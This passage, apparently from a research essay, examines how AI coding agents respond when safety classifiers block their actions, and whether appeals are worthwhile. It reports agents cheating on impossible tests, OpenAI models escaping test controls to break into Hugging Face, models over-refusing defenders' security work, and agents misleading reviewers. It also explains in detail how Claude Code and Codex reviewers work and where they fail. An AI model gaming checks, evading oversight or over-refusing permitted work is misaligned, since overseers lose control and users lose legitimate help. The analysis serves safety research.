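Older models varied in the same way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. When agents could flag the task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An operator therefore can't assume that a channel that works for one model will work for another.

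### Difficult tasks without a safe exit

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some used riskier methods the longer they worked. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

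About a fifth of the tasks accounted for nearly all of the discussion, which fits the idea that agents misbehave when they are stuck. But this evidence comes from one incident and was gathered afterwards, and the misbehavior had other causes. Training had reinforced some forms of cheating, agents picked up goals from one another, and the tests ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It is not known how much a safe exit would have achieved by itself.

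One detail suggests that an exit works better if somebody answers. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. Gomez suggests that if the agents had reported this belief, a human could have corrected it. A channel that only acknowledges receipt would not have corrected it.

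OpenAI is expanding its use of training graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, agents may need less encouragement in the prompt to use a channel for objecting.

### What carries over to appeals

These studies suggest that many agents will use an official route for objections when the prompt recommends it, and that agents with such a route misbehave less. Operators can act on this today, because adding a channel and a clear policy takes little work. Going from these findings to a case for appeals requires several further steps, and there is little evidence for them.

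The agents in these experiments reported defects or obstacles, but none argued that a classifier had misjudged its action. Finding a fault in a test is a technical problem with a checkable answer, which is the kind of work coding agents are good at. To contest a block, an agent has to compare its own action with a policy and admit when the policy forbids that action.

The prompts also encouraged agents to report. Gomez told them that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", and Chen and colleagues told them that they didn't have to finish. Operators can write the same thing, so this is not a flaw if the aim is to reduce cheating. But encouraging appeals has drawbacks, because every appeal against a rightful block takes up a reviewer's time and could lead to a wrong reversal.

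The biggest difference from an appeal is that no agent gained a capability by reporting. Gomez's tool returned the same acknowledgement whatever the report contained, and in the other two coding experiments asking for a human ended the run, so a false report brought the agent nothing except a way out of the task. A successful appeal gets the branches deleted and the task finished, which is what training rewards. The figure of 153 accurate reports out of 154 is therefore better read as an upper limit on the accuracy of appeals than as a forecast. Gomez also notes that in other researchers' work, agents competing with one another filed false reports.

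For the same reason, no agent in the coding experiments had its objection rejected, and these studies have no data on whether agents accept a rejection.

### An experiment on appeals themselves

A direct test needs blocks that researchers have deliberately made wrongful or rightful. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a useful model because it pairs tasks that differ in a single detail, so the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. A researcher could build the branch example the same way, with two copies of the repository. The block would be wrongful in one copy and rightful in the other, where three branches hold unfinished work. The written policy, the developer's request, the agent's command and the classifier's refusal would be identical in both, but the agent could find out which copy it has by running one command.

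After the refusal, each run would fall at random into one of four groups:

1. The agent learns only that the command did not run.
2. The agent also learns which rule the classifier applied and why.
3. The agent gets the reason and an escalation channel.
4. The agent gets the reason and can appeal.

Sankar and colleagues' results are why one group gets only an explanation. Without that group, a researcher could credit the appeal with an improvement that the explanation produced. Comparing the reporting group with the appeal group would show what changes when an agent has something to gain.

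At first, the reviewer should be a simple program that checks the repository and always rules correctly, so that reviewer errors don't affect the results. It could answer some appeals in seconds and others only after a long delay, to test whether agents look for a workaround while they wait. Half the prompts should describe the appeal process neutrally, and half should encourage agents to use it.

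The main result would be how much more often agents appeal wrongful blocks than rightful ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 blocks 100 are wrongful, and that agents appeal 80% of the wrongful ones and 20% of the rightful ones. The reviewer then receives 80 appeals that should succeed and 180 that should fail, so 31% have merit. In general, if w is the share of blocks that are wrongful, and agents appeal wrongful blocks at rate a and rightful blocks at rate b, the share of appeals with merit is

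wa / (wa + (1 − w)b).

If a and b are equal, this reduces to w, which is 10% in the example and no better than picking blocks at random. So an agent that appeals everything, even in well-written appeals, doesn't help the reviewer decide which blocks to review.

Researchers should also record whether the agent checked the repository before appealing, whether its appeal contained false statements, and whether it tried a workaround before, during or after the review. The tasks would have to be tempting enough that some agents try a workaround, since most of the agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* stopped when a gate blocked them.

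Testing this would take many different tasks, not just many runs. In Gomez's study, the baseline cheating rate ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another, so repeated runs of the same problem added little information. Gomez estimates that 360 runs on nine problems were worth only about 27 independent runs for comparisons that depend on the problem. Chen and colleagues used 102 tasks, which is a better guide to the number needed.

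In the last stage, researchers would train a model further on tasks where it can appeal, rewarding it only for finishing them, and then repeat the test. If the model appealed justified blocks more often, or began to invent facts in its appeals, that would confirm the worry that training teaches models to use appeals as another way around blocks. Researchers would look most closely at the runs where the agent has just lost an appeal and still has access to the hosting website.

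## Estimating what wrongful blocks cost

An appeal can only recover what was lost to a wrongful block, so its value depends on how often classifiers block things they should allow and how much is lost each time. There is some published evidence on how often these mistakes happen, but much less on the size of the loss.

### How often classifiers are wrong

The best-documented classifier is the one behind auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported its error rates in March 2026. In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) from the company's own employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

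The 0.4% is based on about 40 blocks, so it is fairly precise for this group of users. The 17% is less certain because it comes from only nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

Newer figures mostly cover misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89% of the same ones. On a set of hostile actions designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The announcement gives no new rate of wrongful blocks,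 which matters because a classifier can reduce its misses by blocking more. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Estimates of wrongful blocks for this far more varied group of users still have to rely on a rate measured on Anthropic's staff in March.

Other companies publish less. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the Auto-review feature in OpenAI's Codex approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox (the restricted area where an agent can work freely). Users had approved all of these requests, so the other 0.9% would be wrongful blocks if the users had always been right, but users often approve things without reading them. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*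 that the classifier in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but they don't separate wrongful blocks from rightful ones. Each company also sends a different mix of actions to its classifier, so these percentages can't be compared directly.

Error rates are much higher when the request is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks, such as deleting old branches or cancelling stale jobs, in which the permitted targets sat next to very similar forbidden ones. Among the actions the classifier checked, it blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed and let through 70.3% of those it should have blocked. In the branch tasks, it blocked two of ten permitted actions and let through 17 of 22 forbidden ones. Ji and colleagues designed the tasks as a stress test and warn against comparing the results with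 ordinary traffic.

A test from October 2026 falls in between. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode with a different model as its classifier blocked a necessary command in 3.9% of 102 harmless tasks. This rate is per task, so it should be higher than a rate per call.

### From one call to a whole session

If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a session of n checked calls is 1 − 0.996^n. For 50 calls this is about 18%, and for 200 calls about 55%. (Both figures assume that all the calls are harmless and that the 0.4% applies to calls the classifier actually checks, leaving out things like file reads that skip it.)

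*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) provides a rough check on the 0.4% figure. It reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a business software company, included a denial, rightful or wrongful. Wrongful blocks alone would produce that share if sessions averaged around 26 checked calls, so the 0.4% is at least believable.

Independence is the weaker assumption. A classifier that misreads a team's deployment script will probably misread it every time, so fewer sessions will have wrongful blocks, but those that do will have several. This clustering makes wrongful blocks more likely to trip Claude Code's circuit breaker, which stops the agent after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If errors were independent, three wrongful blocks in a row would occur in roughly one in 80,000 sessions of 200 calls. If wrongful blocks do trip the circuit breaker, the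 likely cause is one misunderstanding repeated three times, and a successful appeal after the first block would have prevented the other two.

### Why most blocks may be wrongful

Even with a low error rate, most blocks can be wrongful, because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones. If one in 1,000 calls is dangerous, a million checked calls include 1,000 dangerous ones. The classifier correctly blocks 83% of these, or 830 calls. It also wrongly blocks 0.4% of the 999,000 harmless calls, or 3,996 calls. Only about 17% of all blocks are therefore rightful.

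The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in 10,000, only 2% of blocks would be rightful. A rough upper figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through the company's public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If all of those calls and no others were dangerous, 63% of blocks would be rightful. Most irreversible actions are presumably fine, which suggests a lower share, but the calls that reach a classifier are riskier than average.

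The uncertain miss rate matters much less. Anywhere between 9% and 30%, the share of rightful blocks stays between about 15% and 18.5%.

### When an appeal is worth offering

Suppose somebody appeals every block, and for now suppose that review is free. Let

- p be the share of blocks that are rightful,
- r the chance that the reviewer reverses a wrongful block,
- f the chance that the reviewer reverses a rightful one,
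- B the benefit of a correct reversal, and
- H the harm of a mistaken one.

An average appeal then brings a benefit of (1 − p)rB and a harm of pfH. Appeals are worth offering when the benefit is larger, which means

H/B < (1 − p)r / (pf).

With p at 17%, r at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the limit is about 43. In other words, appeals pay for themselves as long as a mistaken reversal does less than 43 times as much harm as a correct reversal does good. The limit moves a lot with the share of actions that are dangerous:

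| Share of checked calls that are dangerous | Share of blocks that are rightful (p) | Highest acceptable H/B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | about 43 |
| 8 in 1,000 | 63% | about 5 |

Each appeal is harder to justify in ambiguous work, even though wrongful blocks are most common there, because the reviewer sees so many blocks that should stand. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier wrongly blocked a far larger share of actions than in ordinary traffic, but 27 of its 49 blocks were rightful. That puts p at 55% and lowers the limit to about 7.

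The values of r and f are guesses, since nobody has published them for appeals by agents. The experiment by Wu and colleagues gives some idea of what is achievable. They paired each of their 102 harmless tasks with a dangerous one that had the same request and command, except that the command ran a tool that destroyed a file. A model that judged each command from the conversation blocked it in 61.8% of the harmless tasks. When the same model also received a report of what the command had done in a trial run, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks and still blocked 84.3% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer that did this well on appeals would have an r of 0.99 and an f of no more than about 0.16, for a limit of around 30. Real appeals would probably be harder, because one classifier has already flagged those cases as suspicious. A second model reading the same text as the first might have a much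 lower r.

The same arithmetic applies to whether to have a classifier at all, if H also stands for the harm of a miss and B for the loss from a wrongful block. With p at 17%, a classifier without appeals does more good than harm only if H is at least 4.8 times B. Adding appeals with r at 0.9 and f at 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 0.5 times B. For work between these two thresholds, where mistakes in either direction are of similar size, the classifier is worth running only if its blocks can be appealed.

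### Adding the cost of review

If each review costs c, the benefit has to cover that too, and the condition becomes

H/B < ((1 − p)r − c/B) / (pf).

The change is small for a model reviewer. The approver with the trial-run report took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, and its decisions in one task cost about two cents in total. A reviewer that investigates properly would take longer, but still far less time than a person.

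Human review can use up the whole benefit of appeals. Suppose a correct reversal saves the developer ten minutes. If a person needs one minute to decide each appeal, the limit falls from 43 to about 38, and at five minutes it falls to about 14. Beyond about seven and a half minutes, reviewing appeals takes more time than it saves, even if mistaken reversals do no harm.

All of this assumes that somebody appeals every block, which is pessimistic if agents can tell good cases from bad ones. In the earlier example, they appeal 80% of wrongful blocks and 20% of rightful ones. At those rates, the limit with free review is four times as high, at about 173, and the reviewer has far fewer cases to decide.

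These are averages, and H varies enormously between actions. An operator should work out the condition separately for different kinds of action, because a few disastrous reversals can outweigh thousands of useful ones. Anthropic has added "hard denies" to auto mode, which are actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service.

### One retry, one session or one account

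For most blocks on single actions, B is small. A wrongful block in auto mode "costs a single retry", as Anthropic put it, because the agent learns why it was blocked and usually finds another way. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, Auto-review examined 720 and denied seven. Codex took a safer approach after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

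Suppose that a retry takes the developer two minutes, and that a mistaken reversal deletes three branches that take a colleague eight hours to rebuild. H is then 240 times B, well over the limit of 43, so the agent should accept the block and try something else. It might delete the eleven branches that it can show the team has merged and ask about the rest in the morning.

Now suppose the block ends the session. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three finished code changes. A wrongful stop just after it started would have lost seven hours of work. If a mistaken reversal still does eight hours of harm, H is only slightly larger than B, and an appeal is clearly worth offering. When Anthropic designed auto mode, it wrote that ending the session at every false positive would seriously hurt long-running tasks.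 But when Claude Code runs without a user interface, the circuit breaker ends the process because there is no user to step in.

Closing an account can make every agent that runs on it lose weeks of work. H/B may still be as high as for a session, because a mistaken reversal might return the account to someone who was using it for attacks. But an hour of an expert's time, which would be excessive for a single retry, is small compared with a company's loss of its account, so the provider can justify the careful human review that keeps f low.

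### Users who switch the safeguards off

Lost time is not the only cost, because frustrated users can remove the safeguard altogether. Anthropic's announcement in August included figures on how people behave when Claude Code keeps asking for permission:

- In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that exempts some shell commands from approval. Many of these rules exempt everything run through a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
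- 62% of users had turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.
- Users approved 97% of the prompts they did see.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users let Codex run any command starting with the word "python" outside the sandbox. Others switched to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox. People seem to loosen controls as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, people approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they were new to Claude Code, and in more than 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some were probably supervising it by stepping in when needed instead of approving each action.

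Nearly all of this is a reaction to permission prompts, which interrupt people far more often than a classifier does. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Both companies also had a reason to publish the figures, since they were presenting classifiers as the solution. The data show that people will switch off a safeguard that annoys them, but they don't measure how many wrongful blocks it takes before people do so.

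Even if wrongful blocks rarely lead users to switch the classifier off, the effect could decide whether appeals are worthwhile. Suppose one wrongful block in 100 leads a user to switch it off for the next 3,000 calls. With one dangerous action per 1,000 calls, the classifier would have caught about 2.5 dangerous actions during those calls, so each wrongful block leads on average to 0.025 additional dangerous actions. If a quick reversal would keep the user from switching the classifier off, B should include this harm as 0.025H. For every 1,000 blocks, reviewers then mistakenly allow about 17 dangerous actions, but quick reversals prevent nearly 19, so appeals are worth offering however large H is. The 1-in-100 rate is invented, but an operator could measure the real one by checking how often users change their settings soon after a block.

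### Security staff refused during an attack

People who defend computer systems have to handle the same malicious code and commands as attackers, so their work is especially likely to trigger a classifier. *The safety penalty*, an August 2026 opinion piece by Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that the resulting refusals delay defenders when they most need to act quickly. It advises organisations to measure how often models refuse them, but it contains no refusal data and its only evidence is a single case, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

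Hugging Face's original account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how its staff tried to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. This meant sending real attack commands and malicious code to commercial models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own servers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

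Cisco Talos adds that the switch delayed the response. It may have, but the July disclosure doesn't mention a delay. It reports that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that using Hugging Face's own servers had the advantage of keeping the attacker's data and stolen credentials in-house. It also states that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The documented harm was therefore modest, partly because Hugging Face's business is hosting models and it could replace the one it had lost. A hospital or a small business under attack would probably have had to read the log by hand.

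It is also unclear whether these blocks were wrongful in the sense that matters for an appeal. They were wrongful if the provider's policy lets anyone analyse an attack on their own systems. But if the policy reserves such work for customers whose identity the provider has checked, the blocks followed the policy, and Hugging Face needed permission in advance.

Broader evidence comes from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests or gave only vague help. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack. Current models may behave quite differently, but a security practitioner quoted by SC Media still uses Opus 4.6 instead of newer, better models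 because their safeguards increasingly block legitimate analysis.

In the same study, saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Part of the gap could reflect what people were asking for, but when Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to remove the claim, refusals fell to 13.7%. Attackers also claim to be authorised, so there is some reason for a model not to rely on a claim it can't check. An appeal during an attack would need proof that the reviewer can verify within minutes, such as credentials that the provider issued beforehand.

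## Reviewing a single blocked action

Claude Code and Codex both use a second model to judge risky commands, but neither lets the agent ask that model to reconsider a block. They offer other ways to proceed after a refusal, and some of these are close to an appeal.

### Claude Code's two checks

Suppose the developer in the branch example uses Claude Code. Most of what the agent does never reaches the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies any rules the developer has written for particular commands. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, except a few protected ones. Most other actions go to the classifier, including the command that deletes the fourteen branches.

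The classifier first runs a fast check, answering yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If this check flags the command, the same model rereads the same material with an instruction to think it through, and its second answer determines whether the command is blocked. Anthropic uses two stages because most commands pass the fast check, so only the few that don't incur the cost of careful reasoning.

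The second check is in effect an automatic review of the first, and Anthropic's March figures give an idea of how well such a review can work. The fast check flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, and the careful check cleared about 95% of those, leaving the 0.4% reported in the previous section. The careful check also cleared about 11% of the real overreaching actions that the fast check had caught, and about 4% of the synthetic data leaks. In the earlier notation, r is about 0.95 and f is between about 0.04 and 0.11, not far from the guesses of 0.9 and 0.1.

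An appeal would probably do worse than the careful check. The fast check is deliberately crude, so a model can correct many of its mistakes just by thinking about them, whereas an appeal would deal with the blocks that remained after careful thought. Any procedure that reviews only blocks can also let dangerous actions through but cannot catch those already allowed. For this reason, the careful check raised the miss rate on real overreach from 6.6% to 17% in Anthropic's figures.

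If the second check also rejects the command, Claude Code sends the agent a refusal instead of the command's result, along with an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith, look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. In March the agent also received the classifier's reason, but in more recent versions most sessions return only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier".

The shorter message makes it harder for an agent to tailor its next command to evade a rule, but it also leaves an honest agent with less information. The classifier might have blocked the action because of the number of branches, because other people share them, or because the request was vague. An agent that doesn't know which reason applied can neither comply sensibly nor explain why the decision is wrong.

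After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the developer about each action. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves the action it asked about. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, but the session total keeps growing until it triggers a pause. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems.

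In March the circuit breaker would end an unattended run. By September 2026 it no longer did, and the agent carried on without the blocked action. This change saves a night's work that a wrongful stop would have destroyed, but an unattended agent that keeps trying to get past a restriction no longer has to stop.

### Soft and hard denies

Claude Code's default policy is strict about deletions. One case Anthropic adapted from its incident log is almost the same as the branch example. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent listed the shared ones and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern. Anthropic wants the classifier to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Under the default rules, the block in the example is therefore justified even if the team has merged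 every branch.

The team can change that by adding its own rules, written in ordinary English. The classifier applies them in a fixed order, which Anthropic describes in its guide to configuring auto mode:

1. A hard deny blocks the action whatever anyone has asked for.
2. A soft deny blocks it unless an exception or the user's stated intent applies.
3. An allow rule makes an exception to a soft deny.
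4. A user's message overrides any remaining soft deny if it directly and specifically describes the action.

The team might add a rule that allows the agent to delete merged branches when a developer asks. The developer could also name the fourteen branches in a message and tell the agent to delete them, which is specific enough to satisfy the fourth step, unlike a general request such as "Clean up the repo".

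Auto mode has only one built-in hard deny, which covers data exfiltration, the transfer of code, secrets or other sensitive data out of the organisation's systems. Anthropic explained in August that a user who still wants such an action has to switch out of auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

Refusing appeals is sensible here because a leak cannot be undone. A hard deny can still be wrong. For example, a classifier might treat a company's own log storage as an outside destination because nobody has added it to the list of trusted destinations. A person can add it in a few minutes, and sending data there is then no longer exfiltration under the policy. This also fixes every later case, so little is lost by not hearing an appeal about the single upload.

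Administrators might not expect that a developer, who can't delete the organisation's rules, can still add a personal allow rule that makes an exception to one of its soft denies. To stop developers from making exceptions to a rule, the organisation has to write it as a hard deny, or as a permission rule that blocks the command before the classifier sees it. By contrast, the default rules block the agent from changing its own permissions. If the developer has said "wait until I review before deploying", that restriction holds until a later message from the developer lifts it, even if the agent judges that the review has happened.

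### Codex's Auto-review

Codex starts in a sandbox, where the agent can read files, edit those in its workspace and run local commands without review. Deleting branches on a shared server needs network access, which the default sandbox doesn't give, so the agent has to ask. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent, which decides whether the action should run and returns its reasons. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

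OpenAI uses a separate agent as the reviewer because the main one is under pressure to finish the task and may come to treat approval as another obstacle. Trębacz and colleagues also watch for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer. An appeal procedure likewise needs a reviewer separate from the agent making the appeal.

When the reviewer denies a request, Codex passes the reasons to the main agent and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround or indirect execution. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative". Otherwise it should stop and ask the user. Deleting the branches through the hosting website would plainly break this instruction. Deleting only the branches the agent has confirmed as merged, and listing the rest for the developer, would probably comply. If the agent believes the reviewer got it wrong, the only option the instruction gives it is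 to ask the user, who may be asleep.

Codex's circuit breaker ends the agent's turn, which is everything it does in response to one user message, after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The second limit depends on the rate of denials, whereas Claude Code pauses a run after twenty in total. A run with one denial every twenty reviews can therefore go on indefinitely in Codex but will eventually pause in Claude Code. For long unattended work, a limit based on the rate seems better, because a long run can reach a fixed total even when denials are rare.

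Such limits matter in very few sessions if the illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues is typical. In it, Auto-review denied only seven of the 720 actions it examined. The process has no step for reversing a denial, so no reviewer could overturn any of the seven. Reviewing all seven again would add only about 1% to the total number of reviews, so the main drawback of appeals at this level would be mistaken reversals. We can't tell from the snapshot how many of the seven denials were wrongful. Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials, but an agent that was wrongly blocked from deleting fourteen branches and then deletes eleven counts as having recovered.

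Typing "/approve" lists up to ten recent denials, and the user can select one to approve for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action in the same context. The retry goes through Auto-review again, this time with the user's approval shown to the reviewer. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that class of denial, which makes those denials similar to hard denies.

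### What the reviewer sees

Claude Code and Codex give their reviewers quite different material.

| Material | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Commands the agent ran earlier | Yes, except read-only lookups | The relevant ones |
| The output of those commands | No | The relevant parts |
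| Facts from outside the conversation | A few that the software collects | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |

Anthropic removes the agent's words so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent might write that "this target is definitely agent-owned", and the classifier could accept the claim. Anthropic also removes the output of commands, because it can include web pages and files with instructions planted to hijack an AI model, and a classifier that never reads those instructions can't follow them. The agent still reads this output, so a separate check scans it for planted instructions first.

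In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on the set of real overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and the command output. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. When the classifier received only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

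This is the best evidence available on the question, but it is weaker than it looks. The set has only 52 actions, and Anthropic reports only the combined effect of adding the agent's words and the command output. The words may have caused all the harm, in which case adding the output alone could have helped. The trial-run experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests this, since a model wrongly blocked far fewer commands once it received a report of what a command had done. That report came from running the command, so the agent could not distort it.

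The drawback of Anthropic's choice is that the classifier often can't determine where the details in a command came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up properly or made it up, and the classifier receives the same command either way. In the branch example, the agent ran a command that listed the merged branches, but the classifier never received the list because it was part of the command's output.

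Codex's reviewer would see the list. It also sees the agent's updates to the user. Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a note on an early change to the software, suggests that the reviewer also sees a justification the agent writes as part of its request. So the agent can make something like an argument before the decision, and the fuller context should help the reviewer recognise a harmless action. But a persuasive agent or a planted instruction could also mislead the reviewer through the same text. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide hard guarantees.

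A July 2026 comparison of the products doesn't show which reviewer has the better inputs, because most of the difference in results comes from the models doing the work. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. With no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With a reviewer, none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

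Both reviewers lose some information by not seeing the agent's hidden reasoning. An agent might have noted in its reasoning, for example, that three branches hold unfinished work. Both companies treat monitoring reasoning as a separate safeguard that complements the review of actions. This separation seems right for appeals, because agents would have an incentive to tailor their private reasoning to persuade a reviewer who read it.

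An agent's words can also be mistaken for the user's. When an agent gives part of its job to a helper agent, its instruction appears where the user's message normally would, so everything the helper does looks authorised. Anthropic has the classifier check the instruction before the helper starts, while it is still recognisable as the agent's own idea. Similarly, if an agent writes in an appeal that "the developer approved this", the reviewer should look for the approval in the developer's own messages.

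A reviewer can have the right messages and still misread them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as consent, although the user's words didn't cover that action. This matters for appeals because an agent seeking a reversal will quote whatever sounds most like permission.

### Facts that don't depend on the agent

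A reviewer can get many facts from sources other than the agent, which makes the choice between hearing the agent and ignoring it less stark than it appears from the two products. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the Claude Code software, rather than the agent, runs "git status", which lists uncommitted changes in the repository, and shows the classifier the result. Organisations can also use a small program of their own to add facts to a command's output, and the classifier treats these as coming from the software.

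Anthropic responded to the attacks that Apollo Research devised mainly by giving the classifier better context of this kind. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The same change added new data-handling rules, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the better context.

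The classifier still can't always tell whether a push goes to a public or a private repository. In August Anthropic wrote that the classifier checks this, but according to the later configuration guide, it treats a repository as private unless the address, the name or something else it can read suggests otherwise. If the agent looks up the answer, the result doesn't reach the classifier, so the user has to state it.

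For the fourteen branches, a reviewer could check most of what matters:

| Claim in the appeal | Check that doesn't rely on the agent | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asked for this | Read the developer's message in the session record | Whether "old branches" meant these fourteen |
| The team has merged them all | Query the shared repository, not the agent's copy | Merges that git doesn't recognise as merges |
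| Nobody is using them | Look at recent uploads and open requests to merge | Work that a colleague keeps on a laptop |
| The team could restore them | Confirm that a backup holds the latest version of each | Whether anyone would notice the loss in time |

For the second row, Git's standard list of merged branches can miss a branch that was merged. Many teams squash a branch when they merge it, which means they combine all its changes into one new commit (a saved set of changes). The list leaves out such a branch because its original commits never entered the main code. A reviewer that relied on the list would uphold a wrongful block, so it should also query the hosting service, which usually has a record of the merge.

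A fixed program can check the facts more safely than a model that browses the repository, because anyone on the team can write a branch name or a commit message, and either could contain a planted instruction. If the program returns only "merged" or "not merged" and the identifier of each branch's latest commit, its output can't pass those instructions to a model. The identifiers can also protect work that a colleague adds to a branch between the review and the deletion, because the identifier will no longer match and git can block the deletion.

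Some retries work because they supply a missing fact. Claude Code's classifier blocks a forced deletion of a folder if the command refers to the folder only by a variable whose value came from earlier output, because the classifier can't determine what would be deleted. When the agent repeats the command with the full path written out, that particular block clears. Where a rule can work this way, an appeal is unnecessary, because the agent can supply the missing fact without arguing against the block or evading it.

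### An appeal that software can file

Mails.ai, an email service, refuses to send messages that its checks classify as cold outreach or marketing. According to its help page *Ask for a second review of a refused message*, a user can contest a refusal with a button, and a program can do the same by sending a request to a fixed address with the subject and body of the refused message. An agent that sends email for a company could therefore file an appeal by itself. Four answers are possible:

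- "Overturned" clears that exact content for 24 hours, and the identical message goes through.
- "Upheld" means that a second reviewer reached the same conclusion under the same policy.
- "Not_appealable" means that a fixed rule caused the block, for instance a rule against prohibited content, so there is no judgement to review.
- "Not_blocked" means that the service never refused the content and something else went wrong.

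The last two answers are easy to overlook in designing a procedure, but both save effort. An agent that learns its message was never blocked can look for the real fault instead of arguing. The coding tools have a similar problem when the reviewer itself fails. In the first version of Codex's reviewer, described in *Add guardian approval MVP*, a timeout or a garbled answer counted as a refusal. Codex now reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe, so the agent should try again.

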